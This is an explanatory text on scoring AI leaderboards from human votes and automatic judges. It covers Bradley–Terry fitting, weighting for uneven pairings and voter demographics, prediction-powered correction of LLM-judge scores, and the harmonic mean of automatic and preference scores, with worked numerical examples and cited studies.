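Suppose three systems, X, Y and Z, are compared in a balanced round with 50 votes for each pair. X beats Y 30 times, Y beats Z 35 times and X beats Z 38 times. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make these results most probable, which are about 0.52 for X, 0.15 for Y and −0.67 for Z.

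| Pair | Votes won by the first system | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 30 of 50 | 60% | 59.3% |
| Y against Z | 35 of 50 | 70% | 69.3% |
| X against Z | 38 of 50 | 76% | 76.7% |

A system's preference score is the average of its fitted chances of beating each of the other systems. For X, this is (0.593 + 0.767) / 2 = 0.68. Y scores (0.407 + 0.693) / 2 = 0.55, and Z scores (0.307 + 0.233) / 2 = 0.27.

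In this example the scores equal the raw win rates, since X won 68 of its 100 votes, Y won 55 and Z won 27. The best-fitting strengths always predict exactly as many wins for each system as it had, so the average fitted chance equals the raw win rate when every pair has the same number of votes. The model becomes important when some pairs have more votes than others.

A system's preference score also depends on which opponents are in the pool. If a fourth system as weak as Z joins, X's score rises from 0.68 to 0.71, Y's from 0.55 to 0.60 and Z's from 0.27 to 0.35, although none of them has improved. Organisers should publish the list of opponents with the scores and recalculate every score when the list changes.

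If a system wins or loses all its votes, its most probable strength is infinite. To prevent this, Bai and colleagues add a small penalty on extreme strengths, and *MSBench* adds half an imaginary win for each system.

Instead of splitting ties into half-wins before the fit, organisers can include ties in the model. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an account by the company that recruited the participants and ran the study, gives the chances of a win, a tie and a loss as

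e^η / Z, ν / Z and e^−η / Z, where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

Here η is the first system's advantage, and ν rises when voters declare more ties. If two systems are equal (η = 0) and ν is 0.5, the chance of a tie is 0.5 / 2.5, or 20%. Prolific then adds half the chance of a tie to the chance of a win, and sums the result over all opponents. Dividing that sum by the number of opponents gives the preference score used here.

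### When some pairs meet more often than others

Many leaderboards show some pairs of systems more often than others, because votes add little information when one system is clearly better. Petrova and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain. This reduces the number of votes needed but distorts raw win rates, since strong systems are then mostly compared with other strong systems.

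Suppose X, Y and Z win against each other at the same rates as before, but the numbers of votes are very uneven:

| Pair | Votes | Result | Chance of drawing this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 100 | 60 to 40 | 0.16 |
| Y against Z | 500 | 350 to 150 | 0.80 |
| X against Z | 25 | 19 to 6 | 0.04 |

Y has now won 390 of its 600 votes (65%), and X has won 79 of its 125 (63%). Y ranks first by raw win rate only because it played Z, the weakest system, so often. X beats Y in 60% of their meetings and does better than Y against Z.

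An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit accounts for the opponents and ranks X first again, with scores of 0.69, 0.55 and 0.26. Organisers can also weight each vote by 1 divided by the chance of drawing its pair. A vote between X and Z then counts 20 times as much as one between Y and Z, and the three pairs have equal total weight. The fit is then identical to that from the balanced round, with scores of 0.68, 0.55 and 0.27.

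In this example the weights barely change the scores, because one strength per system describes the votes well. Weights are more useful when it doesn't, for instance when Z has a style that beats X but loses to everyone else. An unweighted fit would then mostly reflect the pairs with the most votes, so the scores would depend on how often the organisers scheduled each pair. Weighting also makes the scores noisier. By a standard approximation, the 625 weighted votes are only as informative as about 170 equally weighted ones, because so much depends on the 25 votes between X and Z. Organisers should therefore give every pair a reasonable minimum chance of being drawn, and record that chance when they draw the pair, because it may be impossible to work out afterwards.

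Bai and colleagues use these inverse weights in *3D GameDev Arena*. Their results for four coding agents, all on a scale from 0 to 100, show how much the correction can matter:

| Model | Functional score | Raw win rate | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 62.8 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 30.6 | 35.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 27.4 | 25.9 |

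Astra's lead over Sol shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.1, while GLM's lead over Kimi grows from 3.2 points to 9.9. Astra and Kimi are almost level on the functional score, which comes from running tests on the game's code, but players preferred Astra far more often. Bai and colleagues suggest that this reflects how the agents checked their work. Checks that never displayed the game made up 64% of Kimi's debugging commands, whereas Astra and Sol mostly built and ran the game. This explanation is plausible, but four agents are too few to establish it. Bai and colleagues call their findings preliminary and add that a completed study must disclose the number of valid votes and calculate its uncertainty by participant.

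### Outputs that voters never see

People can only compare outputs that exist, so their votes don't measure how often an agent fails to produce one. Annotators for *VibeVideoBench* always saw two playable videos. They ranked Gemini 4 Argon fourth, although it produced a playable video for only 184 of the 239 tasks. It was also fourth on the LLM judges' scores for delivered videos, but fell to seventh when Diao and colleagues counted each missing video as zero. The human ranking correlated at 0.98 with the judges' ranking of delivered videos, but at only 0.77 with the ranking that included failures.

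The votes did not account for missing videos, and counting them could change the ranking. Argon won 61% of its decisive votes, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash won 51% but delivered nearly every video. If failures are random, a missing video loses to a playable one, and two missing videos tie, a rough calculation lowers Argon's win rate to about 50% and raises DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's to about 56%.

Organisers can apply this rule by recording an automatic loss for a system that fails to deliver when its rival does, as *AUV-BENCH* does in its comparisons of web pages. A failure then lowers both A and P, so it counts twice in the combined score. But a customer who receives nothing would presumably have preferred the rival's page, and leaving failures out of P would invite the same gaming as leaving them out of A. Organisers who prefer to compare only delivered outputs should print the delivery rate beside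 P.

### Whose preferences the score describes

A preference score averages over the people who voted. Suppose a system wins 60% of votes from people under 35 and 40% from older people. If 70% of the votes come from the younger group, its win rate is 54%. But if that group makes up only 40% of the population the leaderboard is meant to serve, the win rate should be 48%, which is a minority instead of a majority. Post-stratification corrects this by weighting each group's win rate by its share of the population instead of its share of the votes.

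Petrova and colleagues' HUMAINE study recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 chatbots in pairs. The participants came from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose the topic and had to exchange at least three messages with both chatbots before voting. The statistical model estimated a general strength for each chatbot plus an adjustment for each group, then weighted the groups to match census data.

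Voters' preferences differed most by age. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older voters and came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best chatbot in the pool. A leaderboard with mostly young voters could therefore have a different leader from one with a balanced sample.

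Reweighting corrects only for traits that the organisers recorded. People who take paid online studies may differ from others of the same age, ethnicity and politics. For the bakery page, the important division might be between bakers and customers, which census weights would not correct for.

Small groups also produce noisy results. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed HUMAINE votes on 15 chatbots, with 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest. Fifteen chatbots make 105 pairs, so the smallest group supplied about 13 votes per pair on average. Prolific handles this by shrinking a group's adjustments towards zero unless the data show a clear pattern, which guards against false differences but can also hide real ones.

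Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, raise an objection that reweighting cannot answer. Even if the voters represent the population perfectly, a single ranking can conceal a large group with different needs. They imagine six models, a to f, and two populations. In the first, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The second has ten equal groups with varied rankings, but every group ranks f fourth.

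The two populations produce the same result in every pairwise comparison, with the model earlier in the alphabet winning 60% of the time. Model f therefore has a preference score of 0.40 and comes last in both, but it is the favourite of 40% of the first population and of nobody in the second. If people try only the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, while 40% of the first see only the three models they like least. Nobody can tell the two populations apart from the vote totals for each pair, however many votes are collected.

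Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for such cases. A list of the top k models passes if, for every model outside it, no more than 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first population the top three fail, because 40% of users prefer f to all of them and the limit is a third. To see whether this could happen in practice, they simulated users whose tastes followed the rankings in 20 categories of Arena prompts. When users within each category had very similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed for the top four and the top five. When their tastes varied more, it failed only for the top five, and when they varied a great deal, it did not fail at all. So the problem can occur on realistic data, but it did not look severe in this simulation. The simulation assumed that each user has one fixed ranking of the models, whereas a real person may want different models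 for different jobs.

The alternative rankings in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* passed the test at every length, but they would be hard to use here. They require several comparisons from each person, chosen based on earlier answers, so organisers cannot apply them to votes they have already collected. They also produce only an order, while the harmonic mean needs a score from 0 to 1.

A simpler response is to keep the Bradley–Terry score and publish it separately for each large group of voters and each type of task. To recognise the first population, organisers also need to link each person's votes under an anonymous code, so they can see whether the same people who choose f over a also choose it over b and c. Two large groups that consistently want opposite things need separate leaderboards, because a preference score near 0.5 could mean that everyone finds a system average or that half the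 voters love it and half hate it.

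## Using the human round to calibrate the automatic score

A human round usually covers only a sample of the 38,000 possible comparisons on a leaderboard with 20 systems and 200 tasks. An LLM judge can cover them all, but its verdicts may differ from people's in ways that favour some systems. Calibration uses the human votes to measure that difference and correct for it. This usually gives a more precise preference score, P, than the votes alone.

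The approach predates LLM judges. *The Price of Debiasing Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) combined automatic scores with human measurements of the scores' errors. Later methods differ mainly in whether they use the automatic scores to choose which items people label, to adjust the final estimate, or both.

### Why random selection matters

Suppose an LLM judge predicts system X's chance of winning each of 1,000 comparisons. On 800 of them, its predictions are right on average. On the other 200, X's page is unusually long, and the judge overestimates X's chance by 0.30. Its average error over all 1,000 is therefore 0.06.

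The organisers don't know any of this, but they can estimate the error by collecting votes on 100 random comparisons. About 20 of these will have long pages, so the judge's predictions will exceed the votes by about 0.06 on average. The organisers can subtract that amount from the judge's average without knowing that length caused the error.

This fails if the organisers choose the 100 comparisons in some other way, such as taking only those where the judge was unsure. If half of those comparisons happened to have long pages, the measured error would be 0.15, and subtracting it would unfairly lower X's score. The organisers can give some comparisons a higher chance of selection, but they have to record those chances and weight the votes accordingly.

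The judge, its prompt and its settings must also stay the same for all 1,000 comparisons. The judge can't have been trained or tuned on the votes used for the correction, because its errors on those votes would probably be smaller than elsewhere.

### Sampling by score

The simplest procedure uses the judge only to decide which comparisons people see:

1. Sort all the comparisons by the judge's prediction and divide them into groups, called strata.
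2. Draw a random sample from each stratum, in proportion to its size.
3. Average the human outcomes in each stratum, then combine the averages, weighting each by the stratum's share of all comparisons.

The result is the stratified human mean. With 1,000 comparisons and 100 votes, it might look like this for system X:

| Judge's prediction for X | Comparisons | Votes | X's average outcome | Contribution to the total |
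|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 500 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| High | 300 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | | 0.53 |

The judge's predictions don't enter the final calculation, so a biased judge can't bias the result. If its predictions were worthless, the strata would be no better than random groups, and the organisers would lose almost nothing.

If the predictions are informative, stratifying prevents unlucky samples, such as a simple random sample of 100 that might contain 40 comparisons from the top stratum and make X look better than it is. If every outcome in the example is a win or a loss, the variance of a single vote is 0.53 × 0.47, or about 0.249. Within the strata it averages 0.205. Stratifying removes about 18% of the variance, so the 100 votes give the same precision as about 122 votes from a simple random sample.

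In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the gain on data that humans had already fully labelled. They hid the labels, let each method reveal a limited number, and compared its estimate with the full human result. Three of the four datasets contained human preferences between chatbot answers. The fourth recorded whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers.

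With a quarter of the items labelled, leaving out the strata raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62% on the preference data and nearly tripled it for one of the question-answering systems. The advantage of using the strata almost disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the judge's scores at random, so it came from the information in the scores.

They recommend this procedure to teams that have automatic scores but no relevant human labels from earlier rounds. Five to ten strata worked in their experiments, and small budgets may need fewer. A leaderboard of twenty systems has 190 pairs, so five strata per pair and two votes per stratum take 1,900 votes. Organisers with fewer votes can group rivals together before they stratify, or use the judge's scores in the calculation instead.

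### Correcting the estimate with PPI

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the size of the automatic scores as well as their order. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation*, apply it to the difference between two systems:

D = Y_L + λ(F_U − F_L)

Here Y_L is the average human difference on the labelled items, F_L is the average automatic difference on the same items, and F_U is the average automatic difference on the unlabelled ones. The weight λ determines how much the automatic scores count.

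Suppose people and a judge both score outputs from 0 to 1. In the judge's scores, the first system leads by 0.10 on 900 unlabelled items and by 0.12 on 100 labelled ones. In people's scores, it leads by only 0.04 on the same labelled items. At a weight of 1, the corrected difference is 0.04 + (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.02. At a weight of 0.5, it is 0.04 + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.03.

At a weight of 1, the calculation takes the judge's estimate of the lead on the unlabelled items, 0.10, and subtracts 0.08, its overestimate on the labelled items. Equivalently, it lowers the human estimate of 0.04 because the labelled sample happened to favour the first system. That system's lead in the judge's scores was larger on the labelled items than on the other 900, so its lead in human comparisons probably would be too.

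If the labelled items are a random sample, F_U and F_L are equal on average over many possible samples, so the adjustment averages zero. D is therefore unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, however biased the judge is. The two sets of marks don't need to be on the same scale, because the weight can adjust for the difference.

### Choosing the weight

The weight affects how much D varies from one sample to another. Let L be the number of labelled items and U the number of unlabelled ones. Let σ_Y and σ_F be the standard deviations of the human and automatic differences on single items, and r the correlation between them. Then

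Var(D) = σ_Y²/L − 2λrσ_Yσ_F/L + λ²σ_F²(1/L + 1/U)

The first term is the variance from human labels alone. The second is the reduction from using a judge whose differences rise and fall with people's, and the third is the noise that the judge adds. The variance is lowest when

λ = r × (σ_Y/σ_F) × U/(L + U)

Putting this weight back into the formula gives

Var(D) = (σ_Y²/L) × (1 − r² × U/(L + U))

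so the share of the variance saved is r² × U/(L + U). In the example, U/(L + U) is 0.9. If r is 0.5 and both sets of differences have the same spread, the best weight is 0.45:

| Weight | Corrected difference | Variance compared with human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 100% |
| 0.45 | 0.031 | 77.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 77.8% |
| 1 | 0.020 | 111% |

A weight of 1 makes the estimate less precise than ignoring the judge. In theory, the best weight gives an estimate at least as precise as one from human labels alone, but organisers have to estimate that weight from the labelled items, which adds noise.

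Suppose the differences on single items have a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% interval is then about 0.04 ± 0.10 from human labels alone and 0.03 ± 0.09 with the correction. Both intervals include zero, so 100 labels are too few to show which system people prefer. The judge's scores on all 1,000 items give 0.10 ± 0.03, which excludes zero, but this interval covers only the sampling error in the judge's scores and doesn't account for how those scores may differ from human preferences.

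### How the intervals performed

Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested this on six machine translation datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and between 1,098 and 1,955 source texts. People had scored every translation, so the true human difference between any two systems was known. Each of 1,000 trials used the human scores for 20 to 200 texts and treated another 800 as unlabelled.

The intervals based only on GEMBA, an LLM judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. With the PPI correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone. This is strong evidence against publishing a judge's error bars as if they described human preference, but it comes from translation, where people scored each output separately instead of voting between two.

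The correction is less reliable with very few labels. In simulations with two equal systems and 20 labelled items, a standard test that should have found a false difference 5% of the time found one up to 12.3% of the time. This was mainly because the test estimates three quantities from the data (two variances and the relationship between the human and automatic differences) and then treats them as exact.

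A permutation test stayed close to 5%. The organisers first subtract the average automatic difference. They then swap the two systems' names on a random selection of items, which reverses the sign of both the human and the automatic difference, and recalculate the weight and the corrected difference. They repeat the swap and recalculation about 1,000 times. If few of the shuffled results are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

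Gao, Sicilia and Shi also recommend labelling both systems' outputs for the same texts. Labelling different texts for each system raised the variance of the corrected difference by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. A round of side-by-side votes already follows this recommendation, because each comparison uses the same task for both systems.

### How many votes a judge can save

When there are far more unlabelled items than labelled ones, the share of human labels saved is close to r²:

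| Correlation between human and automatic differences | Labels saved | Labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 960 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 840 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 640 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 360 |

Because of the square, a mediocre judge saves very few human labels. On the six translation datasets, the best automatic metric would have saved between 9% and 19% of them, and BLEU, a much older metric that counts matching phrases, would have saved at most about 4%.

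An automatic judge can rank systems very well and still save few human labels. On the Japanese–English data, the metric XLsim had the highest correlation with people's average scores for the systems (0.987), but it would have saved only about 6% of the labels. Averaging over many texts cancels most of a metric's errors, whereas the saving depends on how well the metric predicts the difference between systems on each text. LLM judges reach rank correlations of about 0.95 on chatbot leaderboards, but this doesn't show how many human votes they could replace.

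Disagreement among voters also limits the saving. If two voters agree on a comparison with probability a, and each side wins about half the time with no ties, r² can't exceed 2a − 1, even with a perfect prediction of how the public would split. The 77% agreement between annotators in *MSBench* would cap the saving at 54%, and agreement of two thirds would cap it at a third.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, found that no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. This limit applies to the newest systems. Their result concerns a judge's accuracy, which has no exact counterpart when the labels are matters of taste, but it is still a good reason to doubt any plan in which an existing model replaces most of the human labels when evaluating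 a better one.

The judge also costs money. Suppose a vote costs $1 and a judge verdict one cent. Judging every comparison on the 20-system leaderboard in both orders takes 76,000 verdicts, or $760. If the round would otherwise need 4,000 votes and the judge saves 9% of them, the organisers save $360 on votes and lose $400 overall. They can estimate the saving cheaply by calculating r on the first few hundred votes before they pay for the remaining verdicts.

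### Stratifying and correcting together

Liu and colleagues found that correcting the estimate added little once they had stratified the sample. With ten strata in each group of items, the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. They calculated the weights for this correction from the complete human labels, which no real organiser would have. When they estimated the weights from the labels revealed so far, the correction sometimes made the error slightly larger.

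Correction was much more useful without strata. On the preference data, one simple version reduced the error by about 5% to 38%. Stratification and correction mostly use the same information, so if strata already give the sample the right mix of high-scoring and low-scoring items, there is little imbalance left to correct.

Organisers with enough votes should therefore stratify without adding a correction. Those with few votes can use fewer strata and test whether a correction helps. With 100 labels on one of the preference datasets, dividing each of four task groups into ten strata left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each. Using five strata per group gave a smaller error.

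Liu and colleagues also tried collecting more labels where the judge's predictions suggested that human outcomes would vary most. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge predicted with near certainty that the answers in the top stratum were supported by their evidence, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five. People judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. The rule therefore collects fewer labels where the judge is overconfident.

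This uneven allocation gave smaller errors for most systems, but it identified the best of the 19 systems less often than the proportional allocation did. With 250 labels per system, it succeeded in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for the proportional allocation. With 100 labels, it chose the wrong winner in 14.2% of trials, compared with 10.1%.

This is because a ranking depends on the differences between scores. If two systems are labelled on many of the same questions, an unusually easy set of questions raises both scores, and most of that error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The uneven allocation weakened this cancellation and made the individual scores of the winner and its closest rivals less precise. Organisers who care most about first place should test their sampling plan on an old, fully labelled round and count how often it picks the right winner.

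Some methods use the first votes to decide where to collect the rest. This can reduce the error, but the usual error bars no longer apply, because the early results affect their own weight in the final average. In one version, 95% intervals contained the full human result only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system.

How much such methods appear to help also depends on the baseline. One method that chooses individual items to label had a smaller error than uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but a smaller error than the proportional stratified mean for only four. It also exceeded its nominal budget in about 48% of trials.

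### Correcting a whole leaderboard

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, extended PPI from two systems to a full Bradley–Terry ranking. Fitting that model minimises a loss, which is a measure of how badly the strengths predict the votes. They replace the ordinary loss with

loss on human votes + λ × (loss on the judge's unlabelled verdicts − loss on the judge's labelled verdicts)

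This has the same form as the correction for two systems. The organisers can convert the resulting strengths into preference scores in the usual way.

The test used 3,355 comparisons among six chatbots from Chatbot Arena, each judged by both a human and GPT-4. The correction increased the effective size of the human sample by up to 50%, so the same precision would take up to a third fewer human votes. With only 25 human preferences, GPT-4's verdicts alone tended to exaggerate the differences between chatbots. This error would distort H even if the order stayed the same.

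In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues produced rank intervals from the same mixture of evidence. Their method estimates every system's win rate and the uncertainty in those estimates, including the errors they share. It then checks whether equal win rates are still plausible for each pair of systems. A system's best possible rank is one more than the number of systems that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number that are clearly worse. With 12 systems, two of them clearly better and six clearly worse, the interval runs from third to sixth.

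With enough human votes, all the intervals are correct at once with a probability the organisers choose, such as 95%. This guarantee holds even if the judge disagrees with people. The intervals that Chatzi and colleagues built from the verdicts of LLM judges alone were often inconsistent with human preferences. Their win rate counts a tie as a win for neither system, so organisers who use the method for P need to count it as half a win for each.

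### Provisional scores for new systems

When a system launches, it has no votes with which to correct the judge. At that point, Arena publishes a provisional score using a tool called AutoEval. AutoEval relies on a reward model, which is trained on millions of Arena's past votes to give each answer a single number, higher for answers people are more likely to prefer.

To score a new system, AutoEval gives it real prompts from the site that other systems have already answered. The reward model scores the new answer and the existing one, and AutoEval converts the difference into a probability that the new system wins. Arena uses these probabilities as votes for the new system, combines them with the human votes on all the other systems, and calculates the ranking as usual. This takes less than an hour. The leaderboard labels the score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted to check it.

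Training on votes seems to help. Arena reports that its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose LLM judges. To test the complete tool, it trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored more than 40 systems, using models released after that date. The correlation with the eventual human ranking was above 0.98. Its accuracy at choosing the better of two systems depended on the gap between their human ratings:

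| Gap in Arena points | Stronger system's share of decisive votes | AutoEval's choice of the better system |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 | More than 52.2% | Right every time |
| More than 10 | More than 51.4% | Right more than 90% of the time |
| Less than 5 | Less than 50.7% | Not testable, because human votes can't separate the systems |

The middle column uses the usual conversion from Elo points. These results are impressive, since even a 15-point gap reflects only a slight preference. But every mistake in the second row must involve a gap between 10 and 15 points, so the tool was less accurate in that range than in the row as a whole. Gaps of that size are common near the top of a crowded leaderboard.

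The test is also Arena's own, and past accuracy doesn't guarantee that the tool will be accurate on the next system. That system might have a style absent from the reward model's training data, and Arena notes that people's tastes change too. Organisers who use a similar tool should start random human comparisons at launch. They can then measure the reward model's error on the new system and apply PPI, instead of waiting for enough votes to replace the provisional score.

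### Counting preference twice

A score corrected by any of these methods is an estimate of human preference, so entering it as A would count preference twice.

Suppose A comes from browser tests on the bakery pages, and the organisers decide to calibrate it against the votes. Three systems might then have these scores:

| System | Test score | P | H with the test score | Calibrated score | H with the calibrated score |
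|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works well, looks dull | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Good at both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Looks good, often fails | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

With the original test scores, the balanced system comes first and the other two tie. After calibration, the system that fails half its tests comes first. The calibrated score is close to P for every system, so H is too, and the leaderboard becomes a ranking by votes alone. The harmonic mean no longer penalises uneven systems, because calibration has removed the gap between their two scores.

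The corrected score should replace the P calculated from votes alone. PPI already combines the votes with the judge's predictions and weights each appropriately, so averaging the result with the original votes would not improve it.

A score fitted to stand in for human votes, like the one in *AmbiHTMLBench*, therefore belongs on the preference side, as does a reward model like Arena's. Organisers can make the same mistake less obviously by trying several prompts for the judge that produces A and keeping the one whose scores best match the votes. Each round of selection moves A closer to P, even if the judge is still prompted to assess correctness.

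Organisers can still use human reviewers to correct A, provided they ask the reviewers about the property A is supposed to measure. In *EvoWeb*, the program gave integration tests an average mark of 0.770, while human reviewers gave the same runs 0.720. If the reviewed runs were a random sample, PPI at a weight of 1 would lower the automatic average by 0.05. The corrected score would still measure whether the applications work, so a system that works well but looks dull would keep its high A and low P.

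## Computing the harmonic mean and what it rewards

The harmonic mean of two numbers is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals:

H = 2 / (1/A + 1/P) = 2AP / (A + P)

The harmonic mean is best known from problems about speed. A driver who travels to a town at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h averages 48 km/h, not 50, because the slow leg takes longer. The harmonic mean is the right average there because both legs cover the same distance. Automatic scores average marks and preference scores count wins, so they have no such quantity in common. The reason to use H is therefore how it treats uneven profiles, which is also why it was first used in evaluation.

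### From search engines to AI leaderboards

Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search engine retrieves, and precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. An engine that returns every document has perfect recall but very low precision. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Information Retrieval*, combined the two in a measure of effectiveness, defined as 1 minus their weighted harmonic mean.

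Van Rijsbergen began by assuming that a user might give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but refuse to make the same trade again. Each extra unit of recall is then worth less than the last, and the same goes for precision. The harmonic mean also has these diminishing returns. He admitted that nothing in the data makes one pair of values better than another, so anyone may challenge the assumptions. He also noted that the analysis could apply to factors other than precision and recall.

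The measure spread after Chinchor's *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* introduced it as the F-measure at the fourth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-4), a 1992 evaluation of programs that extracted facts about terrorist incidents from text. Chinchor wanted it to favour systems that balance recall and precision. A system with 50% recall and 50% precision scores 0.50, while one with 20% recall and 80% precision scores 0.32. The organisers took the letter F by accident from a different function in van Rijsbergen's book.

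Leaderboard builders later adopted the idea. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) proposed the harmonic mean for summarising results across language tasks. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) used it to combine accuracy with brevity, and *PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) applied it to seven scores for models that read images.

### Which criticisms of the F-measure apply to H

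Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, call it misleading to defend the F-measure on the common grounds that the harmonic mean suits rates. Precision and recall share a numerator, the number of relevant documents retrieved, so the F-measure equals that number divided by the average of the number retrieved and the number relevant. H has no equivalent interpretation. It isn't a probability, and an H of 0.64 has no meaning apart from the A and P used to compute it.

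Christen and colleagues also consider the choice of the harmonic mean arbitrary, since the geometric mean gives diminishing returns too. This criticism applies fully to H, because Van Rijsbergen's assumption about users rules out the ordinary average but doesn't single out one replacement.

*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) lists further flaws. Some, such as ignoring correctly rejected items, concern only classification, but the paper's example of the word "water" applies more widely. If the word is a noun 90% of the time, a program that always guesses "noun" gets 100% recall and 90% precision, for an F-measure of about 0.95, without analysing the sentences. No way of averaging the two scores could reveal this, because both are already inflated. Likewise, H will be high if a polished appearance impresses both the LLM judge and the voters.

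The most serious objection concerns the weights. H can be rewritten as an ordinary weighted average:

H = [P/(A + P)] × A + [A/(A + P)] × P

The weight on each score depends on the other score. For a system with A = 0.90 and P = 0.40, the weights are 31% on A and 69% on P, and swapping the scores swaps the weights. Christen and colleagues compare this to measuring with an "elastic ruler". In their view, the importance of each score should depend on the purpose of the evaluation and never on the system being evaluated.

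This objection is decisive for organisers who want a point on either score to be worth the same to every system, and they should use the ordinary average. It is much weaker against organisers who share van Rijsbergen's assumption of diminishing returns, under which a point is worth more to a system that has few of them. The formula still gives the same H to any two systems with the same A and P, but describing the two scores as "equally weighted" would mislead most readers.

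Christen and colleagues also advise publishing precision and recall beside every F-measure. In one of their examples, a classifier with a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650 has the same F-measure, 0.769, as one with a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933. A leaderboard should likewise print A and P beside H.

### The size of the markdown

Subtracting H from the ordinary average shows how much a system loses for being uneven:

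(A + P)/2 − 2AP/(A + P) = [(A + P)² − 4AP] / [2(A + P)] = (A − P)² / [2(A + P)]

Therefore

H = (A + P)/2 − (A − P)² / [2(A + P)]

The markdown grows with the square of the gap. These three systems all have an ordinary average of 0.65:

| A | P | Gap | Markdown | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.096 | 0.554 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.635 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.650 |

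A gap 2.5 times as wide lowers H by 6.25 times as much. At the same average, a gap of 0.10 lowers H by only 0.004, so the choice between H and the ordinary average matters mainly when some systems have very uneven scores.

The markdown also depends on how high the scores are, because their sum is in its denominator. With A = 0.60 and P = 0.10, the gap is again 0.50, but the markdown is 0.179, about half the ordinary average of 0.35.

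H also has a simple relationship to the lower score. If a is the lower score and e the higher one, then

H − a = a(e − a) / (a + e)

This is never negative, so H is at least as high as the lower score. H is also less than twice the lower score whenever that score is above zero, because 2e/(a + e) is less than 2. Srivastava and colleagues print the right-hand side with the sign reversed, as a(a − e)/(a + e), and state that the harmonic mean cannot exceed the lower score. Their example contradicts this, since an accuracy of 0.90 and an efficiency of 0.10 give a harmonic mean of 0.18.

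Because neither score can exceed 1, a system's preference score P also limits H to at most 2P/(1 + P). A system that wins half its comparisons can't get an H above 0.667, even with a perfect automatic score.

### What a gain is worth

Developers will want to know which score to improve. Differentiating H with respect to each score gives the value of a small gain while the other score stays the same:

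∂H/∂A = [2P(A + P) − 2AP] / (A + P)² = 2P² / (A + P)²

∂H/∂P = 2A² / (A + P)²

Dividing the second by the first shows that a small gain in P is worth (A/P)² times the same gain in A.

| A | P | Effect on H of adding 0.01 to A | Effect on H of adding 0.01 to P | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.0019 | 0.0096 | 5.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 | 1.9 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 1.0 |

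Christen and colleagues get a smaller ratio by dividing the two weights in the rewritten formula. For the system with scores of 0.90 and 0.40, this gives 0.69/0.31, or 2.25. Their calculation holds the weights fixed, but raising P also shifts weight towards A, the higher score, so the full ratio is the square of theirs.

So the formula rewards developers for working on the weaker score, unless raising it takes far more effort than raising the stronger one. If adding a point to P takes ten times as much effort as adding one to A, the developers of the system with 0.90 and 0.40 would still gain more by working on A. Many improvements also raise both scores. Repairing the bakery's order form would pass more tests and probably win more votes.

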